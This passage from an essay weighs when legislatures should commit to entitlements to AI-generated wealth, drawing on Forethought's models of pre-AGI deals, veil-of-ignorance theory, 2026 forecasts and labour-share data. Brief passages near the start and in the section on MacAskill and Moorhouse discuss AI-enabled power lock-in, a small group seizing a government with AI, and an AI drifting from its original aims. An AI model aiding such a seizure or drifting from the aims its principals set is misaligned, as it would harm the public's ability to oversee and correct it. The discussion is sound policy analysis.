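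A concentration of power could also make early decisions permanent. Competition from other countries has often forced governments to change, and this pressure would disappear if AI gave one country or group a decisive lead. Its rulers could use ten years of security to secure themselves for another twenty, and then for forty, so they would not need a permanent hold on power at the start. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It could happen while a legislature was still waiting for better information.

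Property in space raises a similar problem. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first owners may be able to keep them indefinitely. A first-come rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to accelerate research. Households that had secured a share of company profits on Earth would then have a claim on only a very small part of the economy.

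Civilisation has changed constantly and few arrangements have lasted, which gives some reason to doubt that society will settle into a lasting one. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks change must continue forever, but it does not show that society is about to settle.

Interpretation is a more serious obstacle. A rule about income would have to deal with kinds of property, and perhaps kinds of people, that its drafters never imagined. An AI would have to keep learning to apply the rule sensibly, and it might drift from its original aims as it learned. Consulting the AI's original version helps only if that version understood the aims correctly and can reason well about a world it has never seen, and nobody knows how to guarantee this. *AGI and Lock-in* argues mainly that such institutions are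 feasible, but powerful people might not want a rule they could never change. MacAskill thinks they often would, given how many rulers have tried to entrench their power, though he is not confident that lock-in will happen.

Permanence on this scale therefore remains speculative and is a weak basis for deciding what a legislature should do in 2027. But the possibility adds to the case against unchangeable terms, because even a small chance of a very long-lasting mistake is a serious risk. And ordinary courts and legislatures alone have kept the Compact in force for a century.

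### From preserving options to acting

People who wait for better information may get it too late to do much with it. This is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. A technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies and workers depend on it, and changing it is expensive.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentions the dilemma in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he explains why his position has changed. In 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous but could not say exactly how. He feared that a detailed law would impose pointless requirements and miss the most important risks. Anthropic's voluntary safety rules had already had this problem, though the company could rewrite them more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Many safety advocates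 therefore supported measures that would "preserve optionality" or help governments react quickly later, including transparency laws, export controls on advanced chips, and the collection of data on AI's effects on jobs.

By June 2026 Amodei considered such measures insufficient. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that AI could threaten the security of banks and essential infrastructure, and he thought governments were already at least a year behind. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and AI can change completely in that time. Amodei now wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks. He sees an unusual opportunity because public concern has made politicians more willing to act.

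This reasoning supports early safety rules better than it supports early entitlements. The new evidence is about what AI models can do to computer systems, and is little help in predicting who will eventually earn the profits. Amodei's economic proposals are correspondingly cautious. For now, he wants better measurement and incentives to keep people in work, such as insurance for those who have to take lower-paid jobs. He would add long-term income support if job losses prove large and permanent, and does not choose between a basic income and capital accounts. Yet he also warns that the economy could become stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality. In that case, support that depended on proof of permanent job losses might come too late.

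Leicht and Ball think it would be premature, and even irresponsible, for politicians to promise that the state can solve a problem nobody understands. But they make an exception for young people entering office work, even though they consider the evidence of harm inconclusive. They suggest making part of a young recruit's wages tax-deductible for the employer, perhaps half at first and ten percentage points less each year. A firm that stops recruiting for a few years can start again if it still needs people, but the young people it turned away may never recover the lost start to their careers. Waiting to help them could therefore do permanent harm.

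## Agreements that are possible only while the outcome is unknown

Better information can only help a legislature that decides alone, but it can leave two parties who might share a risk both worse off. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while nobody knows whether lightning will strike the house, but no insurer will sell one after it has struck. Fin Moorhouse's March 2026 Forethought paper on post-AGI agreements applies this reasoning to the years before a possible intelligence explosion, a period in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast.

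Suppose one of two people will end up with 100 and the other with 25, and each has an even chance of getting the 100. Both are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. If they value money by its square root, the gamble is worth as much to each of them as a guaranteed 56.25. If they agree beforehand to split the total equally, each gets 62.5. Both prefer this to the gamble, even though the agreement doesn't increase the total. Once they know who has the 100, that person would lose 37.5 by sharing and has no selfish reason to agree.

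### Two powers and 10,000 units

Forethought's main example is a deal between the United States and China, which each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can take nearly everything. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000.

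Let *p* be the stronger power's chance of winning. The logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the race is worth 4*p* to the stronger power and 4(1 − *p*) to the weaker one. The stronger power would therefore accept a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units instead of racing, and the weaker one 10^(4(1 − *p*)). At even odds this is only 100 units each, although the average result of racing is about 5,000. A deal leaves 10,000 units to divide, so the gain from it is

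G(*p*) = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

| Stronger power's chance of winning | Gain from a deal | Most the weaker power could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| 90% | 6,016 | 6,019 |
| 95% | 3,688 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 879 | 880 |

An even split suits both powers as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. Beyond that point they can still agree, but the stronger power will want more than half.

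The gain from a deal shrinks, on average, as news arrives. Suppose the stronger power's chance is 90% today, and next year's news will move it to either 99% or 81% with equal probability. The two must average 90%, because anyone who expected the estimate to rise would already have raised it. The gain would be 879 at 99% and 8,256 at 81%, which averages about 4,568, compared with 6,016 today. The average falls because good news for the stronger power reduces the gain by more than bad news increases it.

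In symbols, if *p*′ is next year's estimate, then E[*p*′] = *p*. The second derivative of the gain,

G″(*p*) = −16 (ln 10)² (10^(4*p*) + 10^(4(1 − *p*))),

is always negative, so the graph of G bends downwards everywhere. For any curve of this shape, the average of its values at several points is at most its value at the average point, a result called Jensen's inequality. Hence E[G(*p*′)] ≤ G(*p*).

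The two powers will still have 10,000 units to divide next year, so Forethought's description of the lost gain as something that delay destroys is slightly misleading. Delay mainly gives the stronger power a better expected fallback. If they always split the gain equally, the stronger power gets 6,989 units by agreeing now and an average of 7,713 by waiting, so it has reason to hold out. The weaker power has reason to hurry, because its share would fall from 3,011 units now to an average of 2,287 later.

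But waiting also leaves both powers uncertain about the terms, since the weaker one might get 4,134 units or only 440. Both dislike risk enough that the stronger power would accept as little as about 7,490 units now rather than wait, and the weaker as little as about 1,350. These minimums total well under 10,000, so both would prefer a division into 8,000 and 2,000 today to waiting. Forethought is therefore right that both can gain by agreeing early, but the weaker side has to accept worse terms to do so.

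### Citizens and the owners of AI

The couple in the rented flat have almost no chance of ending up in control of the economy, so people like them and the owners of AI have much less uncertainty on which to base a deal than two rival powers do.

Even so, a very weak side has something to gain in this model. If the owners have a 99% chance of winning, they would give up as much as 880 units, nearly 9% of the total, to remove the 1% chance of losing almost everything. If the two sides split the gain equally, citizens would get about 440 units, far more than the single unit they could otherwise expect. At 99.9%, the most citizens could get falls to about 92 units.

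These figures depend heavily on how badly the owners would fare if they lost. An owner who lost a political fight over taxes would probably still be rich. If losing left the owners with 1,000 units instead of 1, they would pay at most 228 to avoid a 1% risk of it. That risk might come from citizens electing a government that nationalised the companies or taxed away most of their profits, since citizens are not going to build a rival AI. Their chance of winning therefore depends largely on their leverage, and would fall as their leverage did.

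Another of Forethought's agreements looks more like what households need. In this one, Annie and Bob don't know how much there will be to divide. The total will be 200 or 20, with equal probability, and each of them owns half. Annie cares only about her average share, while Bob is risk-averse. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 if the total is 200, and she agrees to give him 8 if it is 20. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob ends up with 70 or 18, and he values that gamble as much as a guaranteed 35.5, up from 31.6 without the agreement.

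Households resemble Bob, because a bad outcome would hurt them more than a good one would help, and some wealthy investors resemble Annie. But Bob can buy his insurance because he owns half of whatever there is. The couple own almost nothing, so they would have to offer something else in exchange, such as their votes or their consent to a new data centre. Their reason to hurry would then be that this leverage may not last, and uncertainty about the outcome adds fairly little to it.

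Forethought also considers deals about moral questions. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true, in which case resources would do a hundred times more good. Ben values resources the same whether or not it is true. Each has 50 units, and they agree that Ben will give Ava all of his if the theory is true, while Ava will give Ben 6 of hers if it is false. This nearly doubles the good Ava expects to do, and Ben gains slightly too. They would need a judge they both trusted to decide whether the theory is true, perhaps a future AI. Such deals might interest philanthropists, but they would do little for people who need an income.

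### Risk aversion, shared odds and enforcement

The two-power deal works only if both sides dislike risk. If they cared only about the average number of units, their expected winnings from the race would total 10,001 at any odds, one more than a deal could divide between them, so they would gain nothing by agreeing. States that fear ruin are probably risk-averse. A billionaire who wants to shape the future may be much less so, because the ten-billionth dollar buys about as much influence as the billionth.

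Both sides also have to roughly agree on the odds. If each power believes it has a 95% chance of winning, each demands 6,310 units and no deal can satisfy both. In the model, two powers can still reach a deal when both are quite overconfident, since powers that each put their chances at 90% would demand only 7,962 units between them. A weak side has less room for error. If citizens believed that elections gave them a 75% chance of winning, they would demand 1,000 units, while owners who were 99% sure of winning would offer no more than 880.

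Enforcement is harder. Under an even split, the winner would owe 5,000 units to a rival that it no longer needed and that could not force it to pay. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, so that neither got far enough ahead to break the deal safely. They would have to observe each other's strength, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their arms control treaties, but a power might build the decisive technology in secret.

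The powers could also hand enforcement to AI systems that both could verify, either by having each power's own AI punish it for breaking the deal or by jointly building an armed force to police it. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some combination would hold, but concedes that leaders may find the methods too strange to trust. One reader commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, proposes that the two countries build a single superintelligence together, which would remove the need for a separate enforcer. Another would prefer them to agree not to build one until there is broad agreement on how to do so safely.

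Citizens and companies already have courts to enforce their agreements, but the law limits what they can promise. In most common-law countries, people generally cannot sign away income from a contract that does not yet exist. If a government later gave every citizen a tradeable share in newly valuable resources, such as those of other star systems, most people's wealth might arrive as a windfall that they could not have pledged in advance. If the government auctioned the resources instead, the parties could plan more easily, since they could set aside money to bid. A statute could override these legal limits, but it could be repealed.

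### Behind the veil of ignorance

Forethought compares early deals to choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people pick the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that people with an equal chance of being anyone, who wanted to maximize their own expected utility, would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gave the people choosing even less information and reached a more cautious conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, then allow economic inequality only if it made the worst-off better off than any alternative would.

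Suppose ten people must choose between an economy where everybody has 10 and one where nine people have 20 and the tenth has 5. They would choose the second on Harsanyi's reasoning, even if they valued income by its logarithm, but the first on Rawls's, because anyone might turn out to be the tenth person. The two approaches lead to the same choice in more extreme cases. If the alternative to equal shares of 100 was one owner with 91 and nine people with 1 each, the group would choose equal shares under either approach, provided that extra income matters less to people who already have plenty.

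Some critics, including the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, object that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind anyone. Rawls meant the thought experiment to help people work out what they already believe about justice, not to bind them. The deals that Forethought discusses would be real and so could create obligations, but the people making them would know far more about themselves than the parties Rawls imagined, including whether they own a large part of an AI company.

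Forethought suggests that the more evenly ignorance is spread, the closer a deal will come to maximising everyone's welfare. This is hard to support with Harsanyi's theorems because, according to Mongin and Pivato (2018), they do not extend well from cases where the probabilities are given, as with dice, to cases where people have to form their own estimates, as with an intelligence explosion.

In 1962, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used a more realistic kind of ignorance to explain how self-interested people could agree on a constitution. Their chapter *Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, reproduced by Econlib, considers how many people should have to consent before a group can act. If a few people can decide, their decisions may harm everyone else. If nearly everyone has to agree, bargaining takes more time and effort because each person can hold out for better terms. People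 who cannot predict which side they will be on later, like players settling the rules before a game, will look for the rule that minimizes the combined burden of harmful decisions and bargaining.

Buchanan and Tullock say this argument has "little relevance" to a society that is sharply divided into groups, one of which already has a clear advantage. On purely economic grounds, members of the advantaged group would never agree to give the others an equal say. But they add that the groups need not be completely equal, as long as people can move between them. At present a bookkeeper's daughter might found a company or save enough to become an investor. If AI meant that nobody could earn a fortune by working any more, that would be much less likely, and owners would have less reason to imagine their own families among the non-owners. The possible loss of this mobility is a better argument for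 early action than the couple's 1% chance of winning.

But the same analysis could help the owners. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property. A constitution with that rule would let a fairly small group of shareholders block a later tax or transfer of shares.

### When uncertainty stops a reform

Uncertainty can also prevent people from agreeing to something that would benefit most of them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, imagine an economy in which a reform would make 60% of people better off by 0.2 each and the other 40% worse off by the same amount. If everyone knew who would gain, the reform would pass. But only 40% of people already work in the industry that will benefit. The remaining 60% know that a third of them will gain and two-thirds will lose, but not which group they will be in. Each of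 them expects to lose 0.067 on average, so they vote the reform down.

This does not depend on risk aversion or irrationality. Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them later regret. In another of their examples, 70% of people lose 0.067 and 30% gain 0.3. Nobody in the larger industry knows who will gain, so each expects to gain 0.015 and votes for the reform. Once it has passed, people find out who lost and can repeal it. The outcome is biased towards the status quo because voters who reject a reform learn nothing about how it would have worked, and so keep rejecting it.

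Fernandez and Rodrik suggest this explains what happened when Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opened to trade. Authoritarian governments imposed the policy against the wishes of business, and businesses later became its firmest defenders. In *Resistance to reform*, Ciccone (1998) uses the same model to show that uncertainty may help a reform survive as well as pass. People move into activities that benefit from the reform and then vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it had they known everything at the start.

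The obvious remedy is for the winners to compensate the losers, as they would under Forethought's deals. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that voters may not believe this promise, because a majority may gain by breaking it once the reform is in place. The two accounts are therefore closer than they seem, since uncertainty makes a deal attractive if people can rely on the promised transfers, but can make them prefer the status quo if they cannot.

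Whether uncertainty helps voters agree on entitlements depends largely on what they are unsure about. A bookkeeper who cannot tell whether AI will take her job has good reason to want insurance against losing it. But if a reform would replace her unemployment insurance and pension rights with shares of unknown value, she has reason to vote no. Adding the new entitlement to existing benefits would avoid some of this resistance, though somebody would still have to pay for it.

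In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters who reject a trade reform keep what they have, but voters who reject an entitlement to AI wealth may lose their wages anyway. They will then learn a good deal about who is losing work and could well change their minds, but by that time the owners may need their consent less.

### Agreeing before people know enough

The main objection to early deals is that people would be making enormous decisions before they were wise enough to make them. The concern is that they may later see that they reasoned badly even given what they knew at the time, not that some of them will lose the bet. Someone might sell a share of future wealth because a larger income seems pointless, and only later think of the good that money could have done. Many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers for trivial sums in the 1990s. A person who makes such a mistake today can usually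 earn some of the money back, but people whose work no longer had value could not.

Forethought proposes several guardrails, including a test that people might have to pass to show they understood a deal before they could enter it. This would protect some people from serious mistakes, but society would have to agree on what counts as understanding, and the test could exclude the people who most need insurance. A test would also make little sense for a benefit that a state gives to everybody.

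An impartial body could also cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. Courts already release people from contracts that they signed under duress, or whose terms are grossly unfair, but poor judgement alone is not enough. Forethought would allow wider grounds, or let the parties name a future AI model that could void the deal. It would be hard to tell a real mistake from regret at the outcome. An AI company that had promised away a tenth of its profits would have a strong incentive to claim that it had misjudged the terms, and plenty of money to argue the case. A voiding rule for entitlements would have to be much easier for households to use than for the companies that owe them money.

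The simplest guardrail is a cap on how much of their eventual claim people can stake. With a 10% cap, for example, even a foolish deal would leave them with most of it. A capped deal may still provide much of the benefit of an uncapped one. Suppose the two powers have even odds but can each promise only a tenth of their winnings. The winner keeps 9,000 units and the loser has 1,001. Each side values this about as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 under an even split. Most of the benefit comes from keeping the loser from ending up with almost nothing, and a fairly small transfer is enough to do that.

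Forethought also suggests restricting some uses of the resources people win, such as building weapons, and limiting how long some agreements last. None of these measures would reliably separate good deals from bad ones. Forethought recommends allowing a few of the most promising kinds of deal first. It is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between states, which it also considers the hardest to achieve.

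### What cannot wait for better AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts that if AI will soon give much better advice than people can, it makes sense to leave some problems until then. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that an AI could find in a few years. But a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government before anyone has built a superintelligence. The group would then control the superintelligence, so people could not ask it to restore the balance of power.

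Other opportunities close before the problem arrives. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and better AI would not necessarily speed up the people involved. Early rules also set precedents, and the main treaty on outer space has lasted almost sixty years with hardly any change. Some groups will also lose their influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers could refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines, but most of that power would disappear once AI could do their research. An office that could register every resident and pay them an income may also be worth building early, even if nobody yet knows how much it should pay.

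Like Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for agreements between rival powers on the grounds that most parties would value a guaranteed 20% of everything more than a 20% chance of all of it. They also apply this argument within a country. Virtually everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power, those people will have more reason to resist any limit on it. While several AI companies are competing and none can be sure of winning, each has some reason to accept a rule that would also restrain its rivals. A company that pulls ahead loses that reason, even though it is the company that it would be most important to restrain.

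## Weighing the two risks and choosing when to commit

A small model with assumed numbers can illustrate the tradeoff between gaining better information by waiting and losing leverage in the meantime. It is mainly useful for showing which disagreements affect when to commit.

### A model with two rates

Suppose an entitlement would be worth 1 if people negotiated it with today's leverage and its drafters knew everything they needed to know. Leverage falls at a rate *h* a year, so after *t* years people can obtain only e^(−*ht*) of what they could obtain now. A rule written today also loses a fraction *a* of its value because its drafters may, for example, tax software when hardware earns the money. This loss shrinks at a rate *k* as they learn. The value of committing at time *t* is therefore

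V(*t*) = e^(−*ht*)(1 − *a*e^(−*kt*))

Let *a* be 0.6 and *k* be 0.2, so that the loss from ignorance halves about every three and a half years. A rule fixed today is then worth 0.4. The best moment to commit comes when a little more learning would improve the rule by the same proportion as the delay would reduce leverage. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives

*t** = (1/*k*) ln(*a*(*h* + *k*)/*h*)

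or an immediate commitment if this is negative. Today the rule is improving by 0.12 a year, which is 30% of 0.4, and the percentage falls from then on. If leverage is declining at a rate of 0.30 or more, waiting never pays.

| Rate at which leverage falls (*h*) | Best time to commit | Value at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.4 years | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 years | 0.61 |
| 0.10 | 2.9 years | 0.50 |
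| 0.20 | 0.9 years | 0.42 |
| 0.30 or more | at once | 0.40 |

Two legislators could want the same entitlement for the couple in the rented flat and still disagree about when to vote for it. One who thinks leverage is falling at a rate of about 5% a year will want to wait until 2032, while one who thinks the rate is 30% will want to vote today. Each may suspect the other of not caring about the couple, but they disagree only about this rate, *h*, and arguing about fairness won't settle that.

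They could also disagree about how fast lawmakers learn, although this has a less obvious effect. At *h* = 0.10, if lawmakers learn very slowly (*k* = 0.05), it is best to commit at once because waiting would teach them little. Doubling *k* from 0.2 to 0.4 only moves the best date from 2.9 years to 2.7, because fast learners soon know enough.

Small errors in the commitment date make little difference. At *h* = 0.10, committing after two or four years gives 0.49 instead of 0.50. A large error in estimating *h* does much more harm. If the legislator who waits five and a half years is wrong about *h* and her colleague is right, people get 0.15 instead of 0.40.

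### Committing to part of it now

The legislature can commit in stages. Suppose 0.3 of the value comes from provisions that need little knowledge of the future AI economy, such as a legal right for every resident to receive some payment. The legislature could enact these now and negotiate the rest at the best later date. At *h* = 0.10 the total would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.497, or about 0.65, compared with about 0.50 for a single commitment.

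Splitting the commitment works only if lawmakers choose the early provisions well. If they knew as little about these as about everything else, the first part would be worth 0.12 instead of 0.3, and the total would fall to 0.47, which is worse than waiting to do everything together. The option to split therefore doesn't justify rushing through whichever part is popular.

The calculation also assumes that the first deal does not use up the leverage needed for the second. It easily could. Companies might argue that they had already paid, and voters who had received something might stop pressing for more. If the first deal uses up a fraction *s* of people's leverage, the total at *h* = 0.10 becomes

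0.3 + 0.348(1 − *s*)

This is better than a single commitment if *s* is below about 43%. The limit is 28% at *h* = 0.05 and 64% at *h* = 0.30, so a partial deal can do more damage to later bargaining and still be worthwhile if leverage is disappearing quickly anyway.

A first deal might even increase leverage, which is partly why Leicht and Ball defend their temporary tax subsidy for hiring young workers. If work is ending, they expect the subsidy to have got voters and the state used to the idea of larger measures, such as job guarantees. They offer no evidence that small programmes lead to large ones, and a politician could just as well present the subsidy as the whole answer.

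### What the 2026 forecasts imply

If leverage vanished all at once when AI reached a certain level, e^(−*ht*) would be the probability that this had not happened by time *t*. Forecasts of AI progress can then give a rough value for *h*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in April and May. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the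 median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, which corresponds to an *h* of about 0.02. Under the table's assumptions, the legislature should wait about nine years.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in June that "powerful AI" was likely if the scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to the computing power used to build it, held for another year or two. If "likely" means at least even odds within two years, *h* is about 0.35 and the legislature should act at once. If the scaling laws themselves have only even odds of holding, *h* is about 0.14 and the legislature should wait a little under two years. The serious forecasts of 2026 therefore cover almost the whole table.

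There are reasons to discount both. Leicht and Ball call AI developers "untrustworthy narrators" about jobs, because so much of their expected revenue depends on office work moving to AI. The panel may underestimate the pace of progress. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on that test in May, before the survey closed. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had also raised their average estimate of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and the experts had raised theirs by about half as much.

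Picking the best expert would not remove the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same panel, found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

The date of AGI is an imperfect guide to when workers lose their leverage. Bookkeepers could lose theirs before any system meets the panel's definition of AGI, and van drivers could lose theirs long afterwards, because the definition leaves out physical work.

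### What the labour figures show

The US labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947 and well below the roughly 60% that economists long treated as normal. On a different measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This could be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income.

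*A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the official share at 63.9% in early 2000, so it has fallen by about 0.7% of its value a year since then. It has fallen faster recently, by about 3.3% in the year after the second quarter of 2025, when it stood at 54.6% (Fortune, 2026). If leverage declined at the long-term rate, the best time to commit would be about fourteen years away. At the recent rate, it would be about seven years away.

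Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, takes the fall in workers' share as a sign that labour's bargaining position has "worsened markedly" in about five years. AI may not be responsible. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, that the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom and came from older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. After the investment boom of the 1990s, cheaper software spread through the economy and wages then rose. Daco does not rule out a similar recovery, but he sees nothing to stop workers' share falling below 50%.

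The jobs figures are also hard to interpret. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.0% in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" because almost everyone who wants a job has one. If so, workers should be able to demand higher pay, yet hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union described a market in which firms neither hire nor fire much, which fits the pay figures better. Workers in that market would be in a weak position to threaten to leave their jobs.

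Nothing here suggests that leverage is falling by 30% a year. But the lack of much change so far is weak evidence that it won't fall that fast later, because wages may not drop until automation is nearly complete. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said at Yale in November that AI had so far caused "relatively little displacement", though it might already be replacing some younger workers. He still wanted the country to prepare for serious disruption, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

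### What the model leaves out

Leverage may rise before it falls. Reuters notes that a backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure partly decided the midterm elections in November, and politicians who just saw colleagues lose their seats may be unusually willing to listen. Suppose leverage grows at a rate of 0.10 for three years and then falls at 0.30. The best time to commit is three years from now, when the value is 0.91. Committing two years later gives 0.58, which is still better than the 0.40 from committing today, but nobody would recognise the peak until it had passed.

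A bad rule can also be worse than none, which the model allows only when *a* is above 1. Leicht and Ball think that banning automation in existing occupations, or requiring a government review before layoffs, would do this kind of harm. They cite research by the economist Philippe Aghion and others which found that strict job protection discourages people from innovating and starting firms, and they expect this to matter more when AI forces companies to reorganise. If *a* is 1.2, a rule written today is worth −0.2. Waiting is then right at every value of *h*, for about three and a half years at *h* = 0.30 and more than six years at *h* = 0.10.

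By contrast, the ability to repair a rule later favors committing early, because waiting then has little option value. If a later legislature can correct most mistakes, *a* might be only 0.2, and it would be best to commit at once whenever *h* was 0.05 or more. The choice of date depends on the kind of rule as much as on the forecasts.

The model also omits the payments that households would receive in the meantime, which are a reason to act earlier. The gain from a deal also shrinks as the likely winners become clearer, and this is another reason to act earlier unless *h* already includes it.

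### Choosing without probabilities

Readers who reject any attempt to put odds on *h* can still use minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice people could have made had they known the facts. If *h* could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.30, the largest regrets occur at the two ends of the range.

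| Time of commitment | Regret if *h* = 0.05 | Regret if *h* = 0.30 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| After 2 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| After 5.5 years | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Committing after about two years is the best compromise. It isn't the ideal time in either extreme case, but it avoids committing far too early or far too late. Enacting the well-understood 0.3 now and the rest after two years reduces the largest regret further, to about 0.05, provided the first deal doesn't weaken people's leverage.

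Someone who cared only about the worst outcome would instead act at once, because that guarantees 0.40 whatever *h* turns out to be, whereas waiting two years could bring as little as 0.33. The same caution favoured delay in the constitutional token tax example, because that tax could leave households worse off than no tax at all.

Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but someone still has to decide which possibilities to consider. If the range includes an *h* of 0.70, at which leverage halves every year, the best compromise falls from two years to about eleven months. People who want to commit early can therefore change the answer by adding an extreme case, and people who want to wait can change it by insisting that a premature rule might be harmful.

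Two years is also little time to pass a major law, so lawmakers who accepted the compromise would have to start drafting almost immediately, before learning much of what they were waiting to find out.

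## How allocation rules favour those already in possession

A legislature that commits to an entitlement must also decide who gets the new rights first. A common answer is grandfathering, or giving new rights to existing users or owners in proportion to what they already hold. A fishing quota, for example, often goes to the boats that have caught the most fish in recent years. The word comes from the American South, where several states in the decades around 1900 exempted men from new voting tests if their grandfathers had been able to vote, an exemption for which very few black men qualified.

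Governments choose grandfathering mainly to get a scheme passed. Existing users know what they would lose and can often block a law, while the people who would gain from a different division are scattered and may not know they would gain. *CO2 Cost Pass Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) describes winning the support of large emitters as a main purpose of free pollution permits in both the United States and Europe.

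### Coase and the first owner

Economists have often tolerated rules that favour those already in possession because of an argument in Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If the law makes clear who owns what, and people can bargain without cost, a resource should end up with whoever can make the best use of it, no matter who owned it first. But if the resource has to be sold to get there, the first owner receives the money from the sale.

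Suppose two factories each emit 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The government gives them ten permits in total, each allowing one tonne, and permits trade at €30 in a wider market. Factory A can stop emitting for €10 a tonne, so it will always cut its emissions. Factory B would have to spend €50 a tonne, so it will always use ten permits.

| Who receives the permits | Factory A | Factory B | Government |
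|---|---|---|---|
| Each factory, in proportion to past emissions | +€50 | −€150 | 0 |
| Factory A | +€200 | −€300 | 0 |
| Factory B | −€100 | 0 | 0 |
| The highest bidders at an auction | −€100 | −€300 | +€300 |

Every row adds up to −€100, the cost of A's cuts. The air is equally clean in each case, and only the distribution of money changes.

*The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2010) examines whether real permit markets have the independence property, meaning that the initial allocation of permits does not affect the total cost of cutting pollution. It finds support for the property in some markets but not in all. The property can fail if trading is expensive, if one firm is large enough to move the price, or if firms can earn more permits by changing what they do. Where it holds, a legislature can hand out permits to win votes without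 making the pollution cuts more expensive.

In an efficient market, a data centre might run equally well whoever owned it, but the income of the couple in the rented flat would depend on whether they owned a share. The first allocation would also matter for much longer if people could no longer save from their wages to buy one later.

### Free carbon permits in Europe

In the first phase of the EU Emissions Trading System, from 2005 to 2007, governments issued more than 2.2 billion permits a year, almost all of them free. About 60% went to power companies, which raised their prices much as if they had paid for the permits.

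A company that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it. At a permit price of €20, a coal station uses about €17 worth of permits for every megawatt-hour it generates, and a gas station nearly €10. In a competitive market, the most expensive station needed at any moment sets the price for all of them. If that is a coal station, customers may pay up to €17 more per megawatt-hour, and a company with free permits keeps the money. A nuclear station gets the same higher price and needs no permits.

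Sijm and colleagues estimate that German and Dutch power companies passed on between 60% and 100% of the permit price. They caution that gas prices were rising at the same time and may explain part of the increase in power prices. In September 2005 Germans argued publicly about whether companies should charge for permits they had received free. The companies held back for a while, then openly defended the practice and resumed it.

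At €20 a permit, the windfall in the Netherlands was an estimated €300–600 million a year. A report for the British government put Britain's windfall at about £800 million a year, although British power companies received fewer permits than they needed and had to buy the rest. Dirtier companies tended to gain most from the free permits because they received more of them.

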